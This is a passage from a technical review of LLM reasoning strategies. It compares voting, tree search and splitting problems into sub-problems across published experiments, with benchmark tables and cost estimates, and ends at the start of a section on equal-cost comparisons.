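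The number of options m is how many different continuations the model has to tell apart, which depends on the problem and how the solution is written. The branching factor k is the number of candidates a program requests, so raising it from three to ten leaves m unchanged. Nadgir and colleagues leave tree search and self-consistency to future work, so their best value of m is not a recommendation for k.

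The two calculations can be combined, because splitting determines how likely each step is to be right and the coverage formula gives the benefit of extra candidates. Suppose that one unit of relative error in the table for 64 answers is 1 per cent at d = 2, and that the bounds are the actual errors. A direct answer is then wrong 64 per cent of the time, and three direct answers with a perfect evaluator succeed 74 per cent of the time. One chain of three four-way steps succeeds about 88 per cent of the time without an evaluator. At d = 6, with one unit equal to 10 per cent, the chain does worse than the three direct answers. It succeeds only about 60 per cent of the time if its three errors are independent, while three direct answers with a perfect evaluator succeed 94 per cent of the time.

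## Early experiments that varied the number of branches

In 2022 and 2023, the researchers who introduced the main branching methods measured how much extra branches helped the models of the time. Besta and colleagues drew on several of these experiments when they claimed in their survey that more branching often increases diversity and accuracy. The voting experiments varied the number of whole reasoning chains. The tree-search experiments mostly varied the beam width b, and none varied k, the number of candidates per step, on its own.

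### Votes over as many as 40 chains

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, tested voting on UL2, LaMDA, PaLM and two versions of GPT-3. They sampled 40 chains per question and compared the most frequent answer with that of a single chain generated at temperature zero. They ran each vote ten times and averaged the results. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K and on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require linking several facts.

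| Model | GSM8K, one chain | GSM8K, 40 chains | StrategyQA, one chain | StrategyQA, 40 chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 | 4.1 | 7.3 | 53.3 | 54.9 |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-001) | 14.6 | 23.4 | 56.7 | 61.7 |
| LaMDA | 17.1 | 27.7 | 65.4 | 67.8 |
| PaLM | 56.5 | 74.4 | 75.3 | 81.6 |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1 | 78.0 | 73.4 | 79.8 |

The stronger models gained more, which fits the theory, since a vote can only find the right answer if it is also the most common one. UL2 gained almost nothing on a task that asks whether a coin is still heads up after four possible flips, scoring 50.4 per cent with one chain and 50.5 per cent with 40. Both scores are about what a model would get by guessing between two answers, and voting among such guesses does not improve accuracy.

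Wang and colleagues tested how many chains a vote needs by repeating it with 1, 5, 10, 20 and 40. Accuracy kept rising up to 40 chains but in most cases soon began to level off, so they suggest starting with 5 or 10 to get most of the gain. They tested UL2 on AQuA, a set of algebra questions with five options, and MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems without options. The results support their suggestion on one task but less clearly on the other.

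| Sampled chains | AQuA | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.7% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 24.9% | 11.3% |
| 10 | 25.3% | 12.3% |
| 40 | 26.9% | 15.0% |

With UL2, sampling ten chains gave 78 per cent of the gain from sampling 40 on AQuA, but only half on MultiArith. A likely reason is that UL2 rarely solved a MultiArith problem, so it needed many chains for the right answer to appear often enough to outvote the scattered wrong ones. UL2's accuracy on AQuA was also close to the 20 per cent expected from guessing, so neither result is a good guide to how a capable model would perform.

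The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. On AQuA, a single chain scored 23.6 per cent at temperature zero but 19.7 per cent when sampled, because sampling sometimes picks worse tokens. Voting over five sampled chains therefore gains 5.2 percentage points over one sampled chain but only 1.3 over the temperature-zero chain, which a user would otherwise have requested.

Wang and colleagues also held the number of candidates fixed and changed how they generated them. With LaMDA on GSM8K, they shuffled the worked examples in the prompt 40 times, generated one temperature-zero answer for each order, and took a majority vote. This scored 19.2 per cent, against 27.7 per cent for 40 sampled chains. On AQuA, UL2 scored 25.3 per cent with ten sampled chains but 21.2 per cent with ten from a token-by-token beam search, which returns the most probable texts. They attribute the difference to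 the lower diversity of beam search. The same number of samples helped much less when they kept the chain with the highest probability under the model instead of taking a vote.

### Trees in the Game of 24

Yao and colleagues tested Tree of Thoughts on their 100 fairly hard puzzles in May 2023, using GPT-4 at a temperature of 0.7. "Best of 100" in the table counts a puzzle as solved if any of 100 attempts was right, so it measures coverage.

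| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 4% |
| One direct answer, without steps | 7.3% |
| Vote over 100 chains | 9% |
| Direct answer, then up to ten rounds of correction | 27% |
| Best of 100 direct answers | 33% |
| Best of 100 chains | 49% |
| Tree search, b = 1 | 45% |
| Tree search, b = 5 | 74% |

If a chain had a 4 per cent chance on every puzzle, a hundred chains would include a solution 98 per cent of the time. The actual figure was 49 per cent because GPT-4 failed all hundred times on about half of the puzzles and succeeded fairly often on some of the others. The vote scored far lower than coverage because the right answer was seldom the most common one. A single direct answer was right more often than a single chain, but a hundred direct answers solved fewer puzzles than a hundred chains, so the correct direct answers must have been concentrated on fewer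 puzzles.

About 60 per cent of the chains had already failed after the first step. The model fixes that step in the first few tokens, before it has worked out where the step leads. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, a chain might begin with 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13 and 13, and these cannot make 24. The arithmetic is correct, and the next two lines may be too, but the prompt has no instruction to go back and try a different first step. Only about a tenth of the chains that survived the first step went on to reach 24.

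Even with b = 1, the model lists and scores several possible moves at each step before the program discards all but one. Going from a chain to b = 1 therefore adds both the alternatives and the evaluator, and most of the benefit of branching can appear with this change. Going from b = 1 to b = 5 lets the search keep good moves that the evaluator failed to rank first.

If all three steps were equally hard, a chain with a 4 per cent success rate would get each step right roughly 34 per cent of the time. The tree search would need roughly 77 per cent per step to reach its 45 per cent success rate with b = 1, and 90 per cent per step to reach 74 per cent with b = 5. Some of the increase from 4 to 45 per cent may come from giving the model a smaller task in each call, with only the remaining numbers shown, rather than from choosing among candidates. Yao and colleagues did not run a search with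 one candidate per step, which would have separated the two effects.

The wider beam gained another 29 points but needed many more calls. If every list held eight moves, b = 1 would take 3 calls to list moves and 72 to score them, while b = 5 would take 11 and 264, about 3.7 times as many in total.

Yao and colleagues also tried GPT-3.5, a weaker model, in each role.

| Model that proposes moves | Model that scores them | Puzzles solved |
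|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 19% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 31% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 64% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 74% |

Replacing the proposer with the better model added 43 or 45 points, depending on the evaluator, while replacing the evaluator added 10 or 12. A weak evaluator was good enough here, perhaps because quick arithmetic is often enough to tell whether two or three numbers can make 24. But the evaluator could not make up for good moves missing from the proposer's list.

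### Writing and crosswords

The creative-writing task gave GPT-4 four random sentences and asked for a coherent passage of four paragraphs, each ending in one of them. The tree search chose one of five plans by vote, then one of five passages. GPT-4 graded the results for coherence from 1 to 10. Over 100 inputs, the average score was 6.19 for a direct answer, 6.93 for a single chain (a plan followed by a passage), and 7.56 for the tree search. Some of the researchers also compared pairs of passages from the single chain and the tree search, without knowing which method had produced which. They preferred the tree search's passage in 41 pairs and the single chain's in 21, and found the other 38 pairs about equal.

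Yao and colleagues did not vary the number of plans, so their experiment cannot show whether five was better than two or three. They did test revising a single draft without branching, which worked about as well on this task as choosing among several drafts. When the model reread its direct answer and revised it up to five times, the average grade rose from 6.19 to 7.67, slightly above the tree's. Revising the tree's passages raised their average grade to 7.91.

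Yao and colleagues tested 20 crosswords, each a five-by-five grid with ten clues. The program prompted GPT-4 five times for words to enter next, merged the suggestions into one list ordered by confidence, and explored the list depth-first.

| Method | Letters right | Words right | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 38.7% | 14% | 0% |
| One chain of thought | 40.6% | 15.6% | 1% |
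| Tree search | 78% | 60% | 20% |
| Tree search that never abandons a position as hopeless | 65.4% | 41.5% | 5% |
| Tree search that never goes back | 54.6% | 20% | 5% |

The last row describes a search that keeps entering the most promising word, for up to 20 steps, and may overwrite earlier ones. Yao and colleagues compare it to a beam of width 1. It got only 20 per cent of the words right, hardly more than a single chain, whereas b = 1 had produced most of the gain in the Game of 24. This is probably because mistakes show up later in a crossword. In the Game of 24, the evaluator can judge the three remaining numbers immediately, but a wrong word in a crossword may fit its own clue perfectly and cause trouble only when the model reaches the words that cross it, at which point alternatives help only if the program can return to them.

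The crossword evaluator also wrongly rejected some positions because it did not recognise rare words, such as "agend", an old form of "agendum". Without the evaluator's judgements, the search found the full solution to four puzzles, three of which the normal search had missed, but it submitted only one of the four because it failed to identify the best board it had visited. The normal search had the same problem to a lesser degree, submitting four correct boards when it would have submitted seven had it always picked its best one.

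### Sixteen candidates per step

*Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning* (Xie, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2023) used a much wider search on ordinary reasoning problems. Its main model was Codex (code-davinci-002), which Wang and colleagues had also tested. For arithmetic, the model wrote its solutions as short Python programs, and each line of code was one step. The search kept five partial solutions and sampled 16 continuations of each, giving up to 80 candidates to score at every step. The score combined the probability of the line under the model with the probability that the model would call the line correct when asked. The search could then keep the five highest-scoring candidates or draw five at random, with better odds for higher scores.

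On GSM8K, a single program from Codex was right 72.0 per cent of the time and took about 300 tokens. The best solution from the search was right 80.2 per cent of the time but took 27,700 tokens. A plain vote over independent programs was about as accurate, at 80.4 per cent, and took 7,400 tokens. When Xie and colleagues ran the search several times and took a vote over all the final solutions, accuracy rose to 85.5 per cent, 5 points above the plain vote, but this took 550,000 tokens per question, 74 times as many.

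The survey by Besta and colleagues says that a higher branching factor in the work of Xie and colleagues led to more diversity and so to better votes. Greater breadth did require more computation, but the experiments behind the claim about diversity varied the beam width and the randomness of sampling. Xie and colleagues report no test that changed only the number of candidates per partial solution. More randomness generally lowered the accuracy of the single best chain and raised that of a vote. Every unlikely line the model samples hurts a single chain, while a vote can outweigh a few bad programs and benefits from the greater variety. A wider beam also helped the vote more than the single chain. With a beam width of ten and the smaller model, Llama-2, the paper reports accuracies of 42.8 and 35.7 per cent, apparently for the vote and the best single chain respectively.

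To compare the methods using similar amounts of computation, the researchers reduced the search to two candidates per partial solution and a beam width of three or four. They used Llama-2 with 13 billion parameters and counted the extra text that the evaluator had to read. The table compares the search with a plain vote.

| Task | Vote | Tokens | Search | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 41.8% | 13,900 | 46.1% | 12,600 |
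| TabMWP (arithmetic with tables) | 43.7% | 1,900 | 49.6% | 1,200 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 71.2% | 5,900 | 74.6% | 5,000 |
| ASDiv (arithmetic) | 66.2% | 2,700 | 67.7% | 2,500 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 30.7% | 6,600 | 31.5% | 6,000 |
| StrategyQA | 71.0% | 2,700 | 70.6% | 2,600 |
| CommonsenseQA | 74.4% | 1,200 | 74.0% | 1,200 |

This narrow search beat the vote on all five arithmetic and algebra tasks and lost very slightly on the two that test general knowledge. Much of this pattern is explained by the evaluator, whose scores for right and wrong solutions differed clearly in arithmetic but hardly at all in the knowledge questions, where the search was close to choosing at random. The search also helped more when solutions were longer. With Codex on GSM8K, it added 5.5 points on problems with fewer than seven steps and 9.8 on those with nine or more, which agrees with the calculation that choosing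 at every step helps most in long solutions.

The search also helped little when the model was already confident. On an object-counting task, Codex scored 96.7 per cent with one chain and 96.8 per cent with the search. Xie and colleagues think that a confident model writes nearly the same continuation each time, even at a high temperature, so sixteen candidates may contain only one idea.

### Wide trees and deep trees

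A program can use a given number of calls to generate more candidates per round or to run more rounds. In *Graph of Thoughts*, Besta, Blach and colleagues (2023) compared a wide, shallow tree with one that had fewer candidates per round but more rounds, while testing a method of their own. They used GPT-3.5 to sort numbers, find the common members of two sets, count the countries named in a text, and merge legal documents. Each task had 100 inputs, except document merging, which had 50.

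The wide trees usually gave somewhat better results but cost much more. In the country-counting task, the wide tree used 80 responses and cost 6 dollars, while the deep tree used 60 and cost 3. This suggests that a user who can accept a slightly worse result may save a lot with a narrower tree. However, width, depth and total spending all changed together, so the comparison does not show which shape is better for the same money.

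### One task, one model and unequal budgets

Experiments that fix the model, task and prompts and vary one number can produce what medical researchers call a dose-response curve. The voting experiments by Wang and colleagues come closest, with five different numbers of votes and ten repetitions of each. Yao and colleagues tried every beam width b from 1 to 5 in the Game of 24, so they have a curve for b but not for k.

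The curve may look quite different on another task. Yao and colleagues chose problems that GPT-4 could not solve in one pass. When they applied a simple tree to 100 questions from each of two other benchmarks, accuracy rose from 86 to 90 per cent on GSM8K and from 82 to 83 per cent on StrategyQA. With so few questions, both gains could easily be due to chance. Yao and colleagues recommend the method for tasks on which chain-of-thought prompting performs poorly.

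In the Game of 24, the tree with b = 5 also cost 57 per cent more per puzzle than the hundred chains. The paper plots both methods against the number of partial solutions visited, but it counts a whole chain as one visit and leaves out the calls for scoring, so the plot does not compare them at equal cost. Other researchers later repeated the comparison with equal budgets.

The accuracy curve for one model also does not carry over to the next. Xie and colleagues report that Codex needed 550,000 tokens per question to reach 85.5 per cent on GSM8K, and they list GPT-4 at 92.0 per cent with a single chain of thought. Within a year of the first voting experiments, one call to a better model was more accurate than the widest search with the old one.

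### Dividing a problem and choosing an option

The Game of 24 and the small crosswords gained most from tree search, but the survey by Besta and colleagues classifies both as simple to decompose, and its reasoning implies that such problems should gain less.

The contradiction disappears once we distinguish dividing a problem into parts from choosing how to solve each part. Both puzzles are easy to divide. A solution to the Game of 24 always has three steps with one equation each, and a small crossword always has ten words, so a model gains nothing from considering other ways to split them up. The difficulty is in choosing. The Game of 24 has up to 36 different first moves, many of which cannot lead to 24, and GPT-4 usually picked a bad one. Extra alternatives help with this choice, provided that the model can propose a good move and the evaluator can recognise it.

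Sorting a long list is just as easy to divide, but it involves few choices. The list can be cut into short pieces anywhere, and each piece has only one correct order. A second attempt at a piece can still catch a mistake, but there is no range of strategies to explore. The survey's advice suits problems like this one, but the survey is wrong to treat easy division as a sign that the choices are easy too.

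The results on GSM8K and StrategyQA fit the same distinction. On GSM8K, GPT-4's first approach was usually sound, so a tree had few bad choices to correct. On StrategyQA, Yao and colleagues attributed the remaining errors to missing knowledge. Generating five strategies instead of one does not supply a missing fact, and GPT-4 has no better information when it evaluates the strategies than when it generates them.

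## Experiments that split problems into sub-problems

When a program splits a problem into sub-problems, it needs a correct answer to each one. Splitting a problem into more sub-problems usually makes each one smaller and easier, but also adds more chances for error.

Suppose a model solves a whole task 50 per cent of the time. If a program cuts the task in half, the model solves each half 80 per cent of the time and merges two correct answers correctly 95 per cent of the time. The whole then succeeds with probability 0.8² × 0.95 = 61 per cent. If the program cuts the task into quarters, the model solves each quarter 90 per cent of the time but needs three merges, so the whole succeeds with probability 0.9⁴ × 0.95³ = 56 per cent. The quarters are easier than the halves, but not by enough to offset the extra pieces and merges. Nadgir and colleagues derive a similar optimum for the number of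 steps in a chain.

The calculation assumes that the parts are independent and together contain everything the answer depends on. This is true of counting the vegetables in a shopping list, because the total is the sum of the counts for the two halves. But when the task is to find the longest run of identical letters in a string, a run may cross the cut, so the program also has to pass on how each piece begins and ends. In many tasks a part needs the result of an earlier part, so an early mistake spoils the later ones. A person or the model also has to find a good place to cut.

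### Least-to-most prompting

In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) had a model list a question's sub-problems and then solve them in order, adding each answer to the prompt for the next one. They mostly used code-davinci-002, the stronger of the two GPT-3 versions in the early voting experiments.

The most striking result for least-to-most prompting was on SCAN, a test in which the model translates commands into actions. For example, "look thrice after jump" becomes JUMP LOOK LOOK LOOK. On the part of the test with the longest action sequences, least-to-most prompting got 99.7 per cent right and chain of thought got 16.2 per cent. Both prompts contained the same 14 worked translations, but least-to-most also had eight examples of how to split a command. Splitting these commands takes little reasoning, because words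 such as "and", "after" and "twice" mark where to cut. Least-to-most prompting failed on only 13 commands, and in seven of them the model treated "after" as "and", which put the parts in the wrong order.

In a second task, the model had to join the last letters of the words in a list, so that "think, machine" gives "ke". Least-to-most prompting starts with the first words and adds one word at a time. The lists in the worked examples had only two or three words, and Zhou and colleagues tested 500 lists of each length.

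| Words in the list | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84.2% | 94.0% |
| 6 | 69.2% | 88.4% |
| 8 | 50.2% | 83.0% |
| 10 | 39.8% | 76.4% |
| 12 | 31.8% | 74.0% |

Each additional word reduced accuracy by about 11 per cent of its previous value with chain of thought, and by about 3 per cent with least-to-most. In nearly all the remaining errors, the model found the right last letter but dropped or doubled a letter when joining it to the others.

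On GSM8K, the school arithmetic problems, the average gain was small.

| Steps in the expected solution | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.7% | 74.5% |
| 3 | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| 4 | 59.4% | 59.7% |
| 5 or more | 39.1% | 45.2% |
| All problems | 60.9% | 62.4% |

Splitting lowered accuracy by 2 points on the shortest problems and raised it by 6 on the longest. The model listed the sub-questions and answered them in one call in this test, so the gain did not come from extra calls. When Zhou and colleagues wrote the split by hand, the model could solve almost every problem it had failed. They acknowledge that a person who can split a mathematics problem correctly has more or less solved it. Their examples of how to split arithmetic problems also did not help the model with other subjects, such as the question "Did Aristotle use a laptop?"

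### Sorting in parts

*Graph of Thoughts*, discussed in the previous section, mainly tested splitting and merging. Besta and colleagues had GPT-3.5 sort lists of digits from 0 to 9 with many repeats. The model could put the digits in order, but in long lists it left out some repeated digits or added extra ones. Their plan for sorting 32 numbers had four stages.

1. The model splits the list into two halves of 16 numbers.
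2. It sorts each half five times, and the program keeps the best attempt at each.
3. It merges the two sorted halves ten times, and the program keeps the best result.
4. It tries ten times to correct the result, and the program again keeps the best.

This takes 1 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 31 calls. The evaluator is an ordinary program that counts adjacent pairs in the wrong order and missing or extra copies of each digit. It needs no model calls and makes no mistakes, but few real tasks allow such an evaluator.

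The plan splits the problem into parts and makes several attempts at each, and it needed both steps. In the paper's example, only one of the five attempts at each half was correct, and the other four each lost a digit. If that were the usual rate, the chance of getting both halves right would be 4 per cent with one attempt at each and 45 per cent with five. Merging was no easier in this example, as the first three merges each contained two errors even though both halves were correct.

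Splitting helped more on longer lists. For 32 numbers, its median number of errors was hardly lower than that of a narrow, deep tree search of similar cost, but it was 61 per cent lower for 64 numbers and 69 per cent lower for 128. On 128 numbers, splitting also made 62 per cent fewer errors than a wider tree and cost at least 31 per cent less. A single chain of thought was much cheaper than any of these methods, but its median error for 64 numbers was nearly three times that of splitting.

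Splitting a problem into more parts also means sending the prompt more times. When the researchers divided a text into more passages to count the countries in it, the worked examples repeated in each prompt became a large part of the cost until the researchers shortened them.

### Splitting into identical sub-tasks

In *Tree of Problems*, Zebaze, Sagot and Bawden (2024) asked whether such tasks require generating and scoring alternatives. In their method, an ordinary program splits the problem into smaller problems of the same kind, and the model solves the smallest ones and merges the answers level by level. Sorting 32 numbers takes seven calls: four to sort eight numbers each, two to merge pairs of sorted lists, and one to merge the two results. The table gives the share of inputs that GPT-3.5 got entirely right.

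| Task | Chain of thought | Tree of Thoughts | Graph of Thoughts | Tree of Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting 32 numbers | 2% | 17% | 28% | 68% |
| Common members of two sets | 7% | 25% | 46% | 65% |
| Counting countries in a text | 0% | 0% | 26% | 31% |

Tree of Problems, the simpler method, did better on all three tasks. Part of its gain in sorting may come from splitting the lists into groups of eight instead of sixteen. It also did better than least-to-most prompting at joining the last letters of words when both used the same number of calls.

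Zebaze and colleagues varied the number of parts on the set task using a newer model, Llama 3 70B. Their experiment comes closest to showing how the effect of splitting changes with the number of parts. They saw very few merging errors, so the last column estimates how often each part was right by assuming perfect merging and independent parts.

| Parts | How the program cut the sets | Entirely right | Implied accuracy per part |
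|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Two rounds of halving | 62% | 89% |
| 4 | One four-way cut | 62% | 89% |
| 8 | Three rounds of halving | 74% | 96% |
| 16 | Four rounds of halving | 47% | 95% |
| 16 | Two four-way cuts | 49% | 96% |

Splitting a problem into eight parts instead of four made each part easier. Splitting it into sixteen made the parts no easier than eight did and only doubled the number of places where something could go wrong. For a given number of parts, the shape of the tree hardly mattered.

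The best number of parts depends on the task. On arithmetic expressions, the smaller Llama 3 8B scored 34 per cent with a chain of thought, 31 per cent with two parts and 57 per cent with four. With two parts, the model solved each one only 55 per cent of the time, so its chance of solving both was about 30 per cent (0.55²). A researcher who tested only two parts would have concluded that splitting does not help on this task.

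Splitting problems in two also lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by 3 to 4 points on logical expressions, arithmetic and counting objects. Sometimes a part was no easier than the whole. The model correctly counted four animals in a list of mixed objects, but when it was given only "three bananas, a nectarine, and a snail", it counted five. In another case it counted five vegetables in each half of a list, then misread one of the fives as a six and answered eleven.

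### A million moves without an error

Some tasks are sequential, so no part can start until the previous one has finished. In the Towers of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, this takes 2^D − 1 moves. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), reasoning models that had to write out the whole solution in one answer failed completely at eight disks (255 moves) and above.

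In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without special reasoning training, to solve the puzzle with 20 disks in 1,048,575 moves. Each call produced one move and the resulting position. The program repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, then passed the winning position to the next step. It discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because these were often signs of confusion.

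If a call is right with probability p and there is a single wrong competitor, the correct answer is the first to lead by v votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^v).

If p = 0.999, the chance of a million correct moves without voting is practically zero. Requiring a lead of two votes raises it to 35 per cent, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9 per cent. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer task needs few extra votes per move. Most moves in the experiment took three votes, though one took 18.

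Several features of the puzzle make this possible.

- The prompt contains the strategy. If the last move was not of the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise, and otherwise make the only legal move that leaves it alone.
- The current position and the last move are all that the next call needs to know, however many moves came before.
- Every step has exactly one correct answer, so the program can count votes by comparing text.
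- The correct answer is also the most likely one, and errors rarely coincide. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 steps, no step went wrong in both.

The researchers had already worked out where to split the puzzle into sub-problems. They distinguished "insight" (finding a strategy) from "execution" (following it) and tested only execution. They also acknowledged that a short ordinary program can solve the puzzle.

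Meyerson and colleagues argue that calls should be as small as possible, because their formula makes the cost grow exponentially with the number of moves per call. With p = 0.999, however, the formula shows the cost rising by only 1 per cent at ten moves per call. It nearly triples at a thousand and becomes prohibitive at ten thousand. The argument for one move per call instead of ten therefore depends on each move being less reliable in longer answers, an effect the formula leaves out.

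They also had the model work out how to split problems itself, using multiplication of two five-digit or six-digit numbers. It repeatedly split each problem in two and voted on both the splits and the answers. With enough votes, it solved all the five-digit problems and 95 per cent of the six-digit ones. This test is more relevant to ordinary problems, but multiplication has a standard method of splitting that schoolchildren learn and that a model has read about many times.

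### Setting the number of parts from the difficulty

If the best number of parts varies, a program could try to predict it. Qasim, Zhang and Rehman (2026), in *Complexity Agnostic Recursive Decomposition of Thoughts*, trained a small model to estimate 30 features of a question, such as how many steps it needs. Their method, CARD, combines four of these features into a score from 0 to 10. The weights are 30 per cent for the estimated number of steps, 25 per cent each for how misleading the question is and its general difficulty, and 20 per cent for the chance that a model with 7 billion parameters would fail.

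If a question scores below 3, CARD gives it to the model directly. Otherwise, it splits the question into the estimated number of steps and scores each step in the same way. The score determines how many alternative thoughts a step gets. A step below 3 gets one, a step from 3 to 6 gets 1.5 times its score, rounded up (five to nine), and a step above 6 gets ten.

The table gives accuracy and tokens per question for Qwen3-1.7B, the largest of the three models tested. RDoLT is an earlier method by Qasim and others that always uses three levels of difficulty with three thoughts each.

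| Method | GSM8K | Tokens | MATH-500 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 87.5% | 1,798 | 84.6% | 1,867 |
| Chain of thought | 85.1% | 816 | 83.1% | 1,189 |
| Tree of Thoughts, b = 3 | 86.8% | 1,542 | 84.9% | 2,047 |
| RDoLT | 87.9% | 1,987 | 85.2% | 2,156 |
| CARD | 89.2% | 921 | 86.8% | 1,089 |

CARD appears to be more accurate and to use fewer tokens than nearly every other method. Removing the estimated number of steps from the score lowered accuracy on GSM8K to 78.4 per cent and raised token use to 1,687. The researchers found that a poor estimate of the steps leads the program to split problems too much, which would make this one of the clearer demonstrations that unnecessary sub-problems do harm.

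The figures need confirmation, though. Qasim and colleagues also report CARD's accuracy on GSM8K for four equal groups of questions, from easy to hard: 94.2, 92.4, 89.1 and 71.2 per cent. These average 86.7 per cent, which is lower than both the reported 89.2 and the score for asking directly. The same calculation for RDoLT gives 82.1 per cent instead of the reported 87.9. It also seems unlikely that a tree search on GSM8K could use fewer tokens than a direct question. The paper does not explain how the program chooses among the thoughts for a step, and the tests cover only mathematics and models with less than 2 billion parameters.

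### When splitting lowers accuracy

*Select-Then-Decompose* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of splitting problems on GPT-4o-mini, with five runs of each. In the table, "list" means the model plans a series of sub-tasks and carries them out in order. "Graph" means the plan also records which sub-tasks depend on which, so independent ones can run in parallel.

| Task | Chain of thought | List | Graph |
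|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.5% | 92.5% | 90.8% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 50.1% | 52.1% | 48.0% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 86.2% | 82.5% | 84.3% |
| Story using the answers to 5 trivia questions | 49.6% | 62.5% | 64.3% |
| Story using the answers to 10 trivia questions | 51.3% | 54.3% | 63.9% |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine facts) | 63.2% | 63.0% | 65.2% |

The graph lowered accuracy on mathematics and programming, where each step tends to depend on the one before. It helped most with the stories, because their trivia questions are unrelated and the model can answer them separately. It used about four times as many tokens as the single-call methods, a large increase for a gain of 2 points on HotpotQA.

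Liu and colleagues also used models of different sizes to plan and to carry out the plan. On MATH, using a larger model to carry out the sub-tasks helped more than using a larger planner. This seems to contradict the finding by Zhou and colleagues that a good split was enough to solve nearly every GSM8K problem. The results probably differ because the parts of a GSM8K problem are simple arithmetic, while a part of a MATH competition problem may still be hard.

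Stronger models gain less from splitting. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) reports that splitting raised the accuracy of Qwen-72B by 26.8 points on Bamboogle, a set of questions that combine two facts, but did little for the leading models and sometimes lowered their scores. The researchers suspect that these models already carry out the necessary steps without being told to.

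A bad split can also cause errors within a single answer. In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025), models had to work out hidden rules from examples, and writing out their reasoning often made them less accurate. The models divided the task wrongly or applied arithmetic to symbols that were not numbers, and later steps built on the mistake.

By contrast, in *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), adding sub-questions to the prompt raised a reasoning model's accuracy on competition mathematics. A second model, trained to write useful sub-questions, supplied them, and the reasoning model could use them as hints within a single answer. But when training always included such hints, the reasoning model came to rely on them and stopped improving.

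Splitting can also help when it is used only during training. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a program creates training examples by splitting problems and combining the answers. The trained model then answers whole problems in one pass.

### One question in two parts and in five

A project report reproduced in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) mentions a model that was asked how many three-digit numbers are divisible by 7 and split the question into five sub-tasks, most of which repeated the same reasoning. The question has two natural parts, counting the multiples of 7 up to 999 and counting those up to 99. There are 142 and 14, so the answer is 142 − 14 = 128. The table shows one way to split the question into five.

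| Sub-question | Answer | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| How many multiples of 7 are there up to 999? | 142 | Needed |
| How many are there up to 99? | 14 | Needed |
| What is the smallest three-digit multiple? | 105 | Redundant |
| What is the largest three-digit multiple? | 994 | Redundant |
| What is a seventh of the 900 three-digit numbers? | 128.57 | Misleading |

The third and fourth answers are correct but unnecessary. They allow a second calculation, (994 − 105)/7 + 1 = 128, which could confirm the first, but a model that omits the + 1, a common mistake, gets 127. The fifth answer is correct as a division but is not a count, and rounding it gives 129. The model that merges the parts may then have to choose between 127, 128 and 129, whereas with two parts it would only have had to do one subtraction.

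Suppose the model answers each sub-question correctly 95 per cent of the time. It then gets both necessary parts right 90 per cent of the time. The harm from the other three depends on how the program uses their answers. If it discards them when merging, accuracy stays at 90 per cent and the three extra calls are wasted. If an error in any part spoils the result, accuracy falls to 0.95⁵ = 77 per cent, before counting the effect of the misleading part.

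Splitting a question into one more part than it needs may even go with better answers. *From Query to Logic* (2025) compared the number of sub-questions a model wrote with the number each question needed. Answers scored 0.48 on average (1 is perfect) when the numbers matched, 0.41 when there was one sub-question too few, and 0.69 when there was one too many. The extra sub-question may work as a check. But the model chose the number itself, so the questions that got an extra one may have been easier. Showing that the extra sub-question caused the improvement would require splitting the same questions both with and without it.

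### Decomposable and complex

Complexity and decomposability are separate properties, though researchers often call a problem complex when they mean that it should be split. For choosing a method, a problem is complex if solving it requires getting so much right that the model often fails in one call. The same question may be complex for a small model and simple for a leading one. A problem is decomposable if it can be split, with a reasonable amount of computation, into parts that the model can solve with little information from the other parts and then merge reliably.

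| | Easy to decompose | Hard to decompose |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple** | Counting the animals in a short list | Recalling a single fact |
| **Complex** | Sorting 128 numbers, or the Towers of Hanoi with a known strategy | A competition problem that the model has no idea how to approach |

Splitting produced large gains almost only on problems that were both complex and easy to decompose. The 2024 survey's suggestion that easily decomposed problems gain less is true only of simple problems. When a complex problem is hard to decompose, most of the work is finding the split, so a program may do better to generate several different approaches.

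Some recent work separates these properties. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) treats decomposability and the dependence of each step on earlier ones as separate characteristics of a task. *An approach for systematic decomposition of complex llm tasks* (2025) rewrites a task as a set of constraints, such as the rules a timetable must satisfy, and uses a formal measure of their complexity to decide where to split it. CARD, by contrast, measures only complexity and splits any question that scores high enough. A short question can score high because it contains a trap, and splitting it into steps does not remove the trap.

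A few dozen examples are enough to measure both properties. The model's accuracy on whole questions indicates how complex they are for it. Its accuracy on the parts, and on merging when it is given correct answers to the parts, indicates how well the questions decompose. Zebaze and colleagues did something similar when they calculated what a perfect merger would achieve. If the model gets all the parts and the merge right less often than it answers the whole question correctly in a single call, the program should not split the question.

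## Comparisons at equal cost

Beating a single chain of thought is weak evidence for a method that uses far more tokens, because a simple majority vote over several chains might have done as well with the same number of tokens.

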